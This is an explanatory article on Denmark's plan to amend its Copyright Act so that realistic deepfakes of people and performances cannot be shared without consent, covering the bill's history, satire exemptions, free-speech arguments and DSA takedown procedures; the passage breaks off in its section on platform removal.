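# Denmark's plan to give people rights over their likeness against deepfakes

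## The June 2025 agreement, existing Danish law and the bill's progress

A deepfake is a digitally made or altered image, sound recording or video that falsely appears to show a real person. Since 2025, Danish governments have been preparing a rule against sharing deepfakes without the consent of the person they imitate. The rule would go into the Copyright Act, which otherwise gives authors, performers and record producers control over what they make. Nine parties in the Folketing, the Danish parliament, agreed on the outline on 26 June 2025, and the culture minister introduced a bill on 8 October 2026. Supporters want to give anyone whose face or voice appears in a deepfake a clear legal ground for having it removed from a platform.

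### What the nine parties agreed

The June 2025 agreement is a two-page text from the Danish Ministry of Culture, *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (2025; roughly, "Safeguard against the sharing of digital imitations of personal characteristics"). Its general protection would stop people from sharing realistic digital imitations of anyone's appearance, voice or similar characteristics without that person's consent. Its performers' protection would do the same for imitations of an artistic performance. Later drafts put the general protection in Section 73a of the Copyright Act and the performers' protection in Section 65a.

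Three of the nine parties were then in government: the Social Democrats, the liberal party Venstre and the centrist Moderates. The other six were opposition parties, from left to right the Red–Green Alliance, the Alternative, the Socialist People's Party, the Social Liberals, the Conservative People's Party and the Denmark Democrats. Together the nine had won 150 of the Folketing's 179 seats at the 2022 election. Of the larger parties, only Liberal Alliance and the Danish People's Party stayed out, which does not necessarily mean they opposed the agreement. Liberal Alliance did have doubts. In a written question dated 14 October 2025 on the parliament's website, the party's Katrine Daugaard asked the minister why he wanted these rights in the Copyright Act.

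The parties wrote that anyone can download an app that quickly makes high-quality manipulated content, and they expected that it would soon be almost impossible to tell such material from the real thing. They worried that false statements would be attributed to real people, and that people would be shown in settings far from the ones the public associates them with. Because such content spreads quickly online, they wrote, this could at worst become a real democratic problem. They also expected performers to suffer, because most people can now easily copy an artist's voice and appearance into a manipulated performance. The two-page agreement does not mention fake nudes, which feature heavily in press coverage of the plan.

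People who spread a deepfake would face no fine or prison sentence under the new rules. The person imitated might get compensation, but only under the ordinary Danish rules on damages and depending on the circumstances. The Danish supervisor and the European Commission can, however, each fine platforms that neglect their duties under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU regulation on how online platforms must handle notices of illegal content. The parties said openly that the new rules exist primarily to trigger those duties. The word "ban", used in many headlines, is therefore slightly too strong, because sharing a deepfake would be unlawful but not a crime.

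The agreement's one sentence on satire allows people to go on sharing satirical depictions "as we know them", since the changes must respect EU law and the free-speech rules of the European Convention on Human Rights. In the following days, AP reported in *Denmark seeks to make it illegal to spread deepfake images* (2025) that the ministry had not specified how anyone would decide what counts as satire.

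Under the agreement, the rules would apply only in Denmark, so a platform could take a fake down for Danish users and leave it up for everyone else. The July 2025 draft, the first version of the bill, also excludes the Faroe Islands and Greenland, according to *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), an unofficial English translation hosted by the European performers' organisation AEPO-ARTIS. The draft covers imitations of all natural persons, including foreign nationals.

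The parties agreed only on rules against sharing deepfakes, so someone who makes one and keeps it on a hard drive would not break the rules they described. The plan is often described more broadly. The Guardian's *Denmark to tackle deepfakes by giving people copyright to their own features* (2025), for example, describes the government as clamping down on the "creation and dissemination" of deepfakes.

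Jakob Engel-Schmidt of the Moderates, then culture minister, presented the plan as a matter of principle. He told The Guardian that the government wanted to leave no doubt that "everybody has the right to their own body, their own voice" (quoted in Schirru, 2025, *Danish Bill Proposes Using Copyright Law to Combat Deepfakes*). That sounds much broader than a tool for getting files removed from platforms, and the difference explains some of the confusion about what Denmark was proposing.

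### What Danish law already offered

Danish law already had many rules that could apply to deepfakes before anyone proposed a new one. But each was developed to address a different wrong, and four real cases from the debate show where the rules stop applying.

*Denmark eyes new law to protect citizens from AI deepfakes*, an Associated Press report of 6 November 2025 reprinted by the Denver Gazette, opens with Marie Watson, a Danish video-game streamer. In 2021 an unknown Instagram account sent her one of her holiday pictures with her clothing digitally removed. In *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), a wire story in the Danish tabloid B.T., the current culture minister, Zenia Stampe, describes how someone turned a photo from her profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. She also says people misused the likeness of Karsten Hønge, a Socialist People's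 Party politician, in hundreds of fake posts about Greenland. Users also cloned the voice of David Bateson, a voice actor, with AI.

**Section 264d of the Criminal Code** makes it an offence to pass on, without right, messages or pictures about another person's private affairs, or pictures that the person can obviously expect to keep from a wider public. Watson's case fits best of the four, but the offence lies in passing the picture on, and an account that sends a fake only to its victim has arguably not done that. The new rules also depend on sharing, so it is not clear that they would have helped her at that moment either. The section is almost useless to Hønge, because an invented opinion about Greenland reveals nothing about his private life.

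The core case of identity misuse under Section 264e of the Criminal Code is posing as another person, for instance by running a profile in that person's name. Many deepfakes do not fit this description. A user who posts a cloned voice under their own username is not posing as anyone, because only the clip is deceptive. People who merely repost the clip are even further from the core case.

The Criminal Code also punishes defamation, which covers statements and acts that are apt to injure someone's honour. A deepfake of a politician making an ugly remark may well qualify, but one in which the remark is flattering or dull does not. Nor does a cloned voice reading a harmless text, even if the person whose voice was cloned objects. Victims normally have to bring these cases themselves, which is slow and expensive, while a video can be reposted in minutes.

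The Marketing Practices Act requires businesses to follow good marketing practice, and a firm that uses a celebrity's face to sell its goods without permission breaches that duty. The Act therefore offers a remedy against fake endorsements if the advertiser can be found. It does not cover private users who share a deepfake because they find it funny or believe it is real.

**Data protection.** The EU's General Data Protection Regulation is, in principle, the broadest of the existing rules. A recognisable picture or recording of a living person counts as personal data, so that person can demand erasure and complain to the Danish Data Protection Agency. But the demand goes first to whoever decided to post the material, often an anonymous account. The regulation doesn't cover purely private use. Where it does apply, the agency or a court has to weigh the claim against freedom of expression,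 with wide exceptions for journalism and art.

Danish courts have developed a right to one's own image without a statute, so a victim who wants to invoke it has to cite case law. Two of the judgments are named after the actor Buster Larsen (1965) and the television presenter Andrea Elisabeth Rudolph (2010). The right is most firmly established where a business uses a famous person's image to sell something. It is much less certain for an unknown person in a clip that nobody makes money from.

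The Copyright Act already happens to help in some cases. Stampe told B.T. that she had taken the manipulated photo herself. As its photographer, she has rights in the picture and could object to someone altering and publishing it. If a friend had taken it, the friend would have those rights. Performers' protection is also limited, because the act gives them control over recordings of what they actually performed, and a voice clone that speaks new sentences need not reproduce any recording.

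The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents creative industries on online infringement, told the Associated Press that thousands of users had shared voice clones of Bateson, known from the *Hitman* video games. When the alliance reported the clones, the platforms asked which rule it was relying on, and it could not name a Danish provision that fitted.

The alliance represents rightsholders and wanted the new law, so its example is an advocate's, and it doesn't prove that Bateson had no case. If a company had used the clone in an advert, marketing law and the right to one's own image would both have been worth trying, and his voice is arguably personal data. The story does support the narrower point that a content moderator with a queue of notices will not work through half a dozen areas of Danish law, some of it unwritten, to decide whether a clip is illegal. EPRS (2026), the European Parliament's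 research service, notes that a person reporting content under the DSA has to give a precise and sufficiently substantiated explanation. That explanation would be far easier to write if one section of the law plainly covered imitation. The case for the plan rests more on this convenience than on a complete lack of existing law.

### From talks to a bill

Engel-Schmidt announced on 24 April 2025 that the government would invite the other parties to negotiate, according to Mondaq's *The Danish Copyright Act*. They reached an agreement nine weeks later. On 7 July the Danish Ministry of Culture opened the July 2025 draft to public comment with a letter, *Høring over udkast til lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret* (2025). It closed the consultation on 21 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Culture closes consultation on Bill amending Copyright Act*. At that stage the ministry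 wanted the rules to take effect on 31 March 2026.

EU countries must notify the European Commission of certain draft technical rules and then usually wait three months before adopting them. The June 2025 agreement provided for this step, and Denmark later submitted a revised text, the notified draft, as notification 2025/0654/DK. The Commission replied on 3 February 2026, according to *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026) from IP Helpdesk, an EU advice service on intellectual property.

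The notified draft moved the starting date from 31 March to 1 July 2026, and in January EPRS was already expecting the rules in July. The ministry had given up on the original date well before the general election on 24 March, so the election does not explain the first missed deadline.

The election is a much better explanation for the second missed date. Four parties reached a coalition agreement only on 1 June, and Mette Frederiksen's new government took office two days later. Engel-Schmidt moved to the tax ministry and Stampe, a Social Liberal, took over culture, four weeks before 1 July. Her party had already supported the plan, signing the June 2025 agreement while in opposition.

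Engel-Schmidt appears never to have introduced a bill himself. The July 2025 draft, the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om ophavsret*, reached the Folketing as an appendix to committee papers and has "UDKAST" ("draft") at the top. In December 2025, Mathiasen, Stilhoff and Bay (2025), lawyers at the Danish firm Gorrissen Federspiel, were still discussing in *Deepfakes* what would happen "if adopted". IP Helpdesk still called the text a draft on 1 June 2026. Press reports that Denmark passed the law in 2025 or early 2026 are wrong.

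Stampe introduced the 2026 bill on 8 October, two days after the Folketing opened its new session. Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) links the bill directly to the June 2025 agreement. Stampe told B.T. that a central aim was to make platforms remove unlawful imitations quickly, and that she hoped the law could take effect at the new year.

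She should have the votes. The nine parties behind the agreement won 139 seats in the 2026 election, down from 150. Even if Venstre, the Conservatives and the Denmark Democrats, all now in opposition, withdrew their support, the four governing parties and their two left-wing allies would have 98 seats, and a majority takes 90. All six signed the agreement in 2025, but it was an outline, and any of them could still object to the details of the bill.

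As of 6 December 2026, the last confirmed step was Stampe's introduction of the bill on 8 October, with no confirmed vote to adopt it and more than three weeks left before the start date she hoped for. A day later, Olson (2026), in *Denmark's unique deepfake law*, a sponsored article by a partner at the intellectual property firm Zacco, wrote of a "law" and a "new deepfake regime". Lawyers sometimes write that way about a bill they expect to pass, so the wording does not establish that the Folketing had adopted it, but it does make it unsafe to assume that the bill was still waiting for its final vote.

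## What could not be shared without consent: ordinary people and performers

Section 73a, the general protection, requires consent before anyone makes a realistic digitally generated imitation of a person available to the public. Much of what it means is explained in the Danish Ministry of Culture's explanatory notes to the notified draft, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, and Danish courts rely on such notes when they interpret a statute. The elements and examples described here come from that draft, so the 2026 bill may differ in detail. The overall design appears to be the same, since B.T.'s report on the bill described both the general and the performers' protection.

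### The rule for everyone

An imitation counts as realistic if people are likely to confuse it with the real person. For copyright in a book or a song, a court instead asks how similar the copy is to the original. Under Section 73a, a digital cartoon that everybody recognises as the prime minister is allowed as long as nobody could mistake it for her. The ministry does not specify whose confusion counts. This matters a lot for voices, because only people who have heard someone speak, such as friends and colleagues, can mistake a clone for that person's voice.

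The ministry wants "digitally generated" to cover anything made by technological means, not only with AI, so a face pasted into a photo with ordinary editing software would count if the result is convincing.

The rule covers the characteristics that make a person recognisable, such as appearance, voice and movements. One can be enough if it would cause confusion by itself. The rule protects only human beings, so a company cannot use it against a fake version of its logo.

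In its notes, the ministry contrasts the elf ears with the green skin and the alien but does not decide each borderline case, so the answers marked "probably" are inferences.

| Imitation | Would Section 73a cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A realistic face with discreet fangs or elf ears | Probably | Small unreal details leave a risk of confusion |
| An otherwise realistic face with neon green skin and pink eyes | Probably not | The departure from reality is obvious |
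| An alien with a real person's features | Probably not | Viewers do not normally take a fantasy being for a real person |
| A person placed in a recognisable fantasy world | No | The setting itself rules out confusion |
| A digital portrait that looks drawn or painted | No | Nobody would confuse it with reality |
| A distinctive voice with no picture | Yes, if people would take it for the real voice | A single characteristic can be enough |
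| A realistic clip shown only at a private party | No | Nobody has made it available to the public |

These answers show how narrow Section 73a is. It targets deception, so it would probably not help a real woman if someone put her face on a green-skinned alien in a degrading scene.

Section 73a uses the Copyright Act's existing definition of "available to the public", which includes online access, public showings and the distribution of copies. Making an imitation without making it available in this way is not covered. A class group chat is harder to classify than the private party, because copyright law's concept of the public predates such groups and the ministry does not discuss them.

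The ministry defines consent almost exactly as EU data protection law does. It has to be voluntary, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person has to give it through a statement or a clear action. Whoever shares the imitation has to prove that they had consent. This helps victims, who would otherwise have to prove that they never agreed.

People can withdraw their consent at any time and in any form, but only for future publication. Someone who posted a clip while the consent was in force did nothing unlawful. It is less clear whether they may leave the clip online, because the ministry does not explain whether that counts as future publication. If the consent was part of a contract, general contract law also applies, and withdrawing consent does not in itself end the contract. An actor who pulls out of an advertising campaign might therefore have to pay for breach.

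The parties can also transfer the consent and the right to keep using the imitation, so an advertising agency could presumably pass both on to its client. This is hard to reconcile with the rules that consent must be specific and that the person can revoke it at will.

Protection lasts for 50 years after the year of the person's death. Anker Jørgensen, a former Danish prime minister, died in 2016, so the rule would cover imitations of him until the end of 2066. H.C. Hansen, who died as prime minister in 1960, would have no protection. The ministry wants to protect surviving relatives and the historical record, but it rejected permanent protection as too great a restriction on expression.

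Section 73a requires the consent of the person imitated, but a dead person cannot give it, and the notified draft names no heir or anyone else who could. Read literally, the section would leave a museum that wanted to exhibit a lifelike talking Jørgensen with no way to get consent before 2067. Section 65a, which protects performers, avoids this problem because it imports copyright law's rules on inheritance.

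The notified draft also lets news media reproduce a fake that is already circulating, if doing so is a natural and necessary part of reporting on current events. They may not use it merely for illustration or entertainment. The July 2025 draft from the Danish Ministry of Culture had no such clause in Section 73a. Under it, a broadcaster reporting on a viral deepfake might have had to blur it, label it or rely on general free-speech rules.

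The core case of identity misuse under Section 264e of the Criminal Code is impersonation, but the section also makes it an offence to pass on material that uses someone's name, picture or other information to improperly manipulate how that person appears. According to the preparatory notes, this can include deepfakes, such as a video edited to include the victim's face so that the victim seems to speak. The offence therefore overlaps with Section 73a. In one respect it goes further than the new rule, because a person who makes a sexual deepfake can already face a fine or up to six months in prison even if they show it to nobody.

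Section 73a is otherwise much easier to breach. The manipulation doesn't have to be improper, and the person sharing it doesn't have to act intentionally. Someone who shares a fake believing it is real still breaches the section. This would be harsh if breaches were punishable, but the draft amends the Copyright Act's list of punishable provisions to exclude Section 73a. Because intent doesn't matter, a platform moderator doesn't have to guess what an uploader was thinking, but may still have to find out whether the person imitated consented, which nobody can tell from the clip.

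### Clearly labelled deepfakes

A label can take a deepfake outside the rule. In its general remarks, the ministry writes that a realistic imitation will not normally create enough confusion for the rule to apply if it clearly states that it is digitally generated. In its detailed notes on Section 73a, the ministry is more cautious and assumes only that a clear label makes confusion less likely. A court following those notes could still find that a small caption under a very convincing video is not enough.

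The Danish Rights Alliance objects to the treatment of labelled imitations. Its concern is reasonable, most obviously because a label does not make a sexual deepfake harmless. Stampe told B.T. that she found it very intrusive to see her own body and face manipulated, even when a clip ended with the word "satire" or appeared on a satire page. A test based on whether people could mistake the imitation for the real thing does not address that complaint.

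Users can also remove a label by cropping out a caption or reposting a clip without its accompanying text. The repost could then break the rule even though the original upload did not, and the victim would have to act against each unlabelled copy.

But extending the rule to labelled imitations would restrict far more expression. The government relies on the confusion test to argue that the plan goes no further than necessary under the European Convention on Human Rights. If the Folketing dropped that test, it would need a different argument and probably much broader exceptions.

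EU law should make labels more common. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, requires companies that provide generative systems to mark the output in a machine-readable format. It also requires professional users of these systems to disclose that a deepfake is artificial. The notified draft gives 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 50. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving providers of systems already on the market more time to add the machine-readable marks, but it did not propose postponing the duty to disclose deepfakes.

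A company that clearly labels its deepfake, as the AI Act requires, may not need the consent of the person shown under Section 73a. A private user who shares a deepfake for fun has no duty to label it under the AI Act, but would need consent in Denmark if it is confusing. The machine-readable mark probably doesn't help either of them, because viewers can't see it.

The AI Act also defines deepfakes more broadly, including objects, places and events. A fake video of a fire at Copenhagen's town hall could require disclosure under Article 50 without breaching Section 73a, if it imitates no real person.

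### Character models and voice lines in video games

The video game industry has objected to the plan over character models and voice lines. Studios often scan actors' faces and bodies to make characters, and can now generate new dialogue from recorded voices.

Much of this would fall outside Section 73a, because the rule does not cover people placed in a recognisable fantasy world. An elf with a famous actor's face should cause no difficulty. Games that resemble real life are harder cases, such as a football game with lifelike players or a detective story with a scanned cast. A studio would need consent for these if the imitations were confusing, though most studios would presumably already have a contract.

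More seriously, an actor could withdraw consent later. Anything already released would remain lawful, but a remake or an expansion could well count as future publication. The studio would then have to rely on its contract, and it is not obvious that a contract could force an actor to accept new imitations.

The notified draft reduces the problem for existing games. Under a transitional rule that was missing from the July 2025 draft, Sections 65a and 73a would not apply to agreements concluded before the law took effect, unless the parties extend them afterwards. The industry's objection therefore looks weak for the back catalogue but stronger for long-running games that studios keep updating.

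Section 65a may matter more for voice lines, because an actor playing a scripted character is giving a performance. Under that section, the ministry wants consent to follow existing practice in copyright law, and it does not mention a right to withdraw consent at any time.

### Performers

Danish performers control recordings of their performances but cannot stop imitation. Authors can stop imitations of their works because their exclusive right covers altered versions. The preparatory notes to a 2002 amendment confirmed that performers have no equivalent right. According to the ministry, no copyright treaty or EU directive regulates imitation of performances either.

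This mattered less when a good imitation took talent. The ministry says more and more tracks on social media and streaming services now copy musicians' vocals exactly. These tracks compete directly with the musicians' own recordings and may embarrass or discredit the musicians.

The test under Section 65a is also whether the imitation could be confused with a real recording or other reproduction of the performance. The rule protects a voice only indirectly, as part of a performance. An AI imitation of an author reading aloud from a book would fall under Section 65a, while a fake television interview with an actor as a private individual would fall under Section 73a. A clone of David Bateson's voice acting out a scripted scene would be a good case for Section 65a. If the clone read out a shopping list, Bateson would probably have to use Section 73a.

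The ministry discusses labels only in connection with Section 73a, so their effect under Section 65a is unclear. Because both sections use the same confusion test, a track marked "AI version" might fall outside the rule, even though it would compete with the singer just as an unmarked one does. Performers would then have no protection in a case very close to the one the ministry uses to justify the rule.

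A tribute band that looks and sounds like the original group can still play live without breaching Section 65a, because its imitation is not digitally generated. The ministry also says it does not want to restrict legitimate cover recordings. It is less clear whether a human singer may use software to sound more like a star, because the definition of "digitally generated" includes simple editing tools.

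The protection again lasts for 50 years after the year of death, which is often much longer than the protection for recordings. If a singer releases a hit in 1970 and dies in 2030, her rights in that recording last until the end of 2040, but her protection against imitations lasts until the end of 2080. The ministry explains that the term runs from death because a clone usually draws on many performances over a long period, so there is no single performance to count from.

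Under collective licensing, performers' organisations could license imitations on behalf of many performers at once. The ministry expects mass use and thinks asking each performer separately would be disproportionately difficult for users. Denmark already uses agreements for some other uses that can also bind performers who are not members of the organisation. The ministry excludes ordinary people's likenesses from this system because they are so closely tied to personality. But an imitation of a performer's singing is surely tied to personality too, so the distinction is less natural than the ministry suggests. It results from the decision to treat the performance as a product that people can trade.

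Section 65a covers only nationals and residents of the European Economic Area (the EU countries plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), while Section 73a covers everyone. An American singer who lives in Los Angeles would have no claim under Section 65a, but she could probably object under Section 73a to a clone that people confuse with her real voice. Danish rules already extend performers' ordinary rights to many countries outside Europe under international treaties, but those treaties do not regulate imitation, so they give her no obvious way to claim under Section 65a.

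The plan also extends Section 65 to performers such as acrobats, magicians and impersonators, a change only partly about deepfakes. The present rule normally excludes them because it protects performances of literary or artistic works. Lawmakers left them out in the early 1960s because they found the group hard to define. The translation of the notified draft uses "artist" for the Danish word *artist*, which traditionally means this sort of circus or variety performer. Under the new rules, an acrobat would get the same control over real recordings of her act as a singer has, as well as protection against imitations.

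The ministry argues for acting now because AI could leave even conventional performers unprotected. It is unclear whether a computer-generated song counts as a work. If it does not, someone who sings it today may have no performer's rights.

It is still difficult to define a performance. The ministry suggests asking whether someone planned or rehearsed it, and whether it has an aesthetic or other artistic character. The ministry excludes sport that is purely a matter of technical skill, endurance or tactics, as well as competitive sport for an audience. A figure skater would therefore probably be protected as a performer in an ice show but not at a championship. Athletes would still have Section 73a, which could cover a lifelike fake of a footballer missing a penalty.

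## Where satire would be allowed and where it would not

The nine parties promised in June 2025 that people could go on sharing satire, and the ministry tries to keep that promise in Section 73a(2), which exempts satire. The exemption matters only for imitations realistic enough to fall under Section 73a, such as a photorealistic video of a minister.

### The exemption and its limit

A court would first have to decide whether the video is mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, criticism of power, social criticism or something similar. If it is not, people may share it only if the person shown has consented. If it is, they may share it without consent unless it is misinformation that could, in the specific case, seriously endanger the rights or essential interests of others. This limit is presumably why EPRS describes satire as excluded from the plan only "in principle".

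The word "mainly" means that one joke in an otherwise serious fake is not enough. The ministry's notes to the notified draft, *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, describe everything on the list as a clear expression of humour, entertainment or ridicule, for example through irony or obvious exaggeration. This description fits parody well but is a poor fit for criticism of power. For example, an activist might make a realistic video in which a minister soberly admits to ignoring a flood warning. The activist has a good claim to the exemption under the wording of the section, but a much weaker one under the ministry's description, which assumes a comic effect.

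The ministry gives several examples of satire that could go too far:

- a realistic fake of the chief of police encouraging vigilante justice
- a fake politician accusing a specific person of a crime, where the parody is not clear
- a fake celebrity urging people to make large financial transactions

In all of these cases, the people in danger may be someone other than the person imitated. Damage to reputation also counts, but only if particularly significant, such as the loss of a job or serious harm to someone's public image. What the satirist knew is irrelevant, so someone who honestly believed that every viewer would get the joke can still lose the exemption.

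The July 2025 draft from the Danish Ministry of Culture has the same two steps in almost the same words. The 2026 bill appears to keep them. Euronews reports that it would still allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless the content is misinformation that poses serious dangers to others. That one-sentence summary is too short to show whether the ministry changed individual words, and a change to "mainly" or "misinformation" could matter a lot.

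The July 2025 draft let news media reproduce imitations of performances, because Section 65a borrowed copyright law's news exceptions, but not imitations of ordinary people. Section 73a(4) of the notified draft adds a news allowance for imitations of ordinary people. This allowance excludes entertainment, so a comedy programme that replays someone else's deepfake as entertainment would have to rely on the satire exemption.

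### Two invented clips and one real one

Suppose someone posts a photorealistic video in which Mette Frederiksen, the prime minister, announces that Denmark's pigs will get the vote. The face and voice could pass for the real ones, but probably nobody would think the event had happened, so Section 73a might not apply. Even if a court found the likeness confusing, the maker would not need Frederiksen's consent, because the clip would be mainly satire and would endanger nobody.

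A small change could alter the result. The ministry wants the joke to be clear in both picture and sound, because people often watch videos on mute or listen without looking. If the clip kept the sow but had Frederiksen calmly tell savers to empty their bank accounts tonight, someone who only heard it could take it seriously. That would come close to the ministry's example about financial transactions.

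A fake without a visible joke is much harder to defend. A page marked as satire might post a realistic fake interview in which an opposition leader makes the plausible statement that her party will cut the state pension after the election. The page's name suggests a satirical purpose, but the ministry's factors mostly concern the imitation itself: its graphic quality, the words, actions, places and people in it, and whether it could plausibly have happened. A court could well conclude that the clip is not mainly satire. It would then not need to find that the clip was dangerous, because sharing a realistic imitation without consent already breaches Section 73a.

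If the court did accept the clip as deadpan satire, whether it kept the exemption would depend on how much harm it could do. A false pension plan might lose the politician votes, but such a plan is neither illegal nor generally considered immoral, so the clip does not closely match the reputational damage the ministry describes. A fake confession to taking bribes would closely match that damage and would probably lose the exemption.

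The ministry's list of protected interests includes life, health, private life, reputation and property. The list is only illustrative, but it leaves out elections, even though concern for democracy is one of the main reasons for the plan. A satirical fake that gave voters the wrong polling date would presumably endanger their rights. It would be harder to show that a fake endangered a protected interest if it only misled voters about a party's policy.

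The manipulated video of Stampe falls between the pig video and the pension interview. She found it intrusive and told B.T. that, at worst, people could mistake the figure for her. The clip would probably be lawful if the joke was clear, even though she found it intrusive. If viewers could miss the joke, the word "satire" at the end would help the maker little, because many of them stop watching before then.

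Stampe concedes that the line will be hard to draw. She wants the courts to decide whether something is satire or just uses satire as an excuse for something unlawful, and she refers to Denmark's strong satirical tradition. Leaving this to judges is reasonable, since no statute could list every kind of joke. But Section 73a carries no penalties, so the courts could clarify the line only when someone was willing to sue. Platforms would have to decide what counts as satire long before there was much case law.

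### Why the government thinks the rule respects free speech

The exemption stems largely from Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. A state may restrict expression only if the restriction is prescribed by law, serves one of the aims listed in the article and is necessary in a democratic society. In *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, the ministry accepts that sharing a deepfake can be protected expression. It also acknowledges that the European Court of Human Rights appears never to have ruled directly on rules against such imitations, so the ministry relies on older cases about art and politics.

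The government's aims clearly qualify under Article 10, which lists preventing disorder and crime and protecting people's reputation and rights. To argue that the law is necessary, the government points to its exceptions for satire and its confusion test. It also argues that individuals can now quickly produce convincing fakes, and that the Danish public has so little experience with them that the potential for damage is unusually large. The argument about inexperience will weaken as people see more deepfakes.

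Under the Court's case law, politicians and heads of state have to tolerate more criticism than anyone else, and civil servants get more protection than politicians but less than private individuals. The ministry wants Danish courts to take this into account under Section 73a, and suggests that prominent business leaders may also have to tolerate more criticism. Courts would weigh the publisher's freedom of expression against the interests of the person imitated and anyone else at risk. Satire would get more protection than material published purely for commercial gain.

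One of the judgments the ministry cites, *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), concerned a painting that combined newspaper photographs of public figures' faces with painted naked bodies in sexual positions. An Austrian politician had obtained a ban on exhibiting it, and the Court held by four votes to three that the ban breached Article 10. The painting is about as close to a deepfake as the older cases get. But the bodies were so unrealistic and exaggerated that nobody could have thought the scene was real, so the judgment helps the maker of the pig video much more than the maker of the pension interview.

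The ministry says very little about whether the satire limit is precise enough to count as "prescribed by law", and the main objection to the clause is strongest on this point. Under the Court's test, people must be able to foresee, to a reasonable degree, what a rule forbids.

### Justitia's objection

Justitia, a Danish legal think tank, raised that objection in its response to the July 2025 draft. It worried that the limit could make it unclear when satire and criticism of power are allowed, particularly because Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". The parliament's culture committee put the concern to Engel-Schmidt in a written question, Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29* (2025), on 14 October 2025.

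The notified draft followed, with a notification message dated 31 October (Kulturministeriet, *Act amending the Copyright Act*, 2025). Its explanatory notes do contain a definition: untrue, misleading or erroneous information that could endanger or harm other people's life, reputation, health or property. The definition helps but is extremely broad. Almost every satirical deepfake is untrue because the person never said the words, and a lot of good satire damages someone's reputation. The definition therefore excludes very little, and satirists have to rely on the separate requirement that the danger be serious and specific.

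An unclear limit threatens satire only if powerful people can use it. They can, because Section 73a requires the consent of the person being mocked. A minister could argue that a clip significantly harmed their public image by linking them to immoral conduct, which is one of the ministry's own examples of serious damage. The ministry would reply that politicians must tolerate more than others. That is a real safeguard, but satire about a minister's immoral conduct is also some of the most valuable. To the extent that the objection rests on this risk, it seems strong for deadpan clips, where the joke is easy to miss.

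The concern that satire is at risk is considerably weaker for obvious caricature. The ministry assumes in its notes, "as a clear starting point", that obvious caricature poses no serious danger. It adds that the clearer the satire is, the more likely the exemption is to apply, even if the content could itself count as misinformation. But the notes don't guarantee an exemption, and many people will read Section 73a(2) without them. Read alone, the section leaves even clear caricature at risk, because the misinformation limit applies to every kind of satire. The ministry could fix most of this by stating in the section itself that clearly recognisable satire is exempt.

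Existing criminal law is not much more precise. The preparatory notes to Section 264e of the Criminal Code mention parody and satire as uses that might not count as "improper" manipulation, so a satirist would also have to guess how a court would weigh the case.

The committee also asked how the government would prevent unintended consequences for free speech, and whether it had documented any deepfakes that threatened democracy in Denmark. The parliament's entry for these questions is marked "not answered" and contains no reply from Engel-Schmidt, though he may have replied later. The explanatory notes partly answer the free speech question by setting out the factors a court should weigh. The ministry describes what deepfakes could do to democracy but gives no Danish example. The fake posts about Greenland that used Karsten Hønge's likeness, which Stampe mentioned a year later, are the closest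 to one. They show that people misuse politicians' likenesses at scale, but they do not document a threat to democracy.

### Parodies of performers

Section 65a, which protects performers, has no misinformation limit. Instead, the Copyright Act's existing exception for parody, caricature and pastiche, Section 24b, applies. Until 2024, Denmark relied mainly on an unwritten parody principle. The Supreme Court upheld that principle in May 2023, in a case about the newspaper *Berlingske*, which had printed a cartoon of Copenhagen's Little Mermaid statue as a zombie and a photo of it wearing a face mask. *Amendments to the Copyright Act enacted* (Foged, 2024) reports that the Folketing wrote the principle into the Act on 4 June 2024, with effect from 1 July.

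A parody under Section 24b has to pass the three-step test in EU copyright law, which allows exceptions only in certain special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work and do not unreasonably harm the rightsholder's legitimate interests. The ministry's examples of parodies that might fail include pornographic uses and uses that link the creator to racist messages. Neither example depends on anyone believing the content, so a realistic imitation of a singer performing a racist version of her own hit could be unlawful even if every listener understood that it was a parody.

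Section 24b is also narrower because it does not mention satire, criticism of power or social criticism. A realistic fake performance that attacks a singer's politics without parodying anything would be much harder to defend than a fake interview making the same point.

The parodist must also have had lawful access to the work, a condition many respondents criticised in the 2024 consultation. Foged explains that critics pointed to *Deckmyn*, the EU Court of Justice's 2014 judgment on parody, which mentions no such condition. The ministry kept it anyway. The condition is awkward to apply to a voice clone, which may draw on hundreds of recordings. If a court asked whether the maker had lawful access to all of them, someone who had used a ready-made app could not know.

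Comedians would have to work out which test applies to each part of a sketch. If a deepfaked singer gives a silly interview and then performs a song, the interview would probably fall under Section 73a(2) and the song under Section 24b.

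## Removal from platforms, compensation and the choice of copyright law

Most people who find a deepfake of themselves will ask a platform to take it down rather than go to court, and the plan's main purpose is to make removal easier. The DSA defines illegal content as anything that breaches EU law or the law of a member state, as long as the national law complies with EU law. The breach doesn't have to be a crime, so Section 73a could make a deepfake illegal content without any criminal penalty.

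### One fake video, from notice to court

Suppose an anonymous Instagram account posts a realistic fake video in which a nurse from Odense boasts about stealing medicine from her patients. Article 16 of the DSA requires Instagram to offer an easy electronic way to report it. The nurse's notice should include the video's exact web address, her name and email address, an explanation of why the video is illegal and a statement that she is reporting in good faith. The explanation is the hard part at present, but under Section 73a she could write that the video shows her face and voice, that somebody made it digitally, that viewers will think it is real and that she never consented.

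Instagram then has to confirm that it received the notice, decide promptly and carefully, and tell her the result. Article 16 does not order it to delete anything, but Article 6 gives it a reason to. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for illegal content it does not know about, but can lose that protection if it learns of the content and fails to act quickly. A notice gives the platform this knowledge only if a careful moderator could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The nurse's video probably meets that standard. A deadpan clip about a politician may not, because the moderator would first have to decide whether the satire exemption applies.

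Either side can appeal a decision through the platform's internal complaints system, free of charge, for at least six months. Platforms may not leave these complaints entirely to software. Either side can also go to a certified dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide but cannot bind the platform. Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million are generally exempt from these appeal rules, but must still accept notices.

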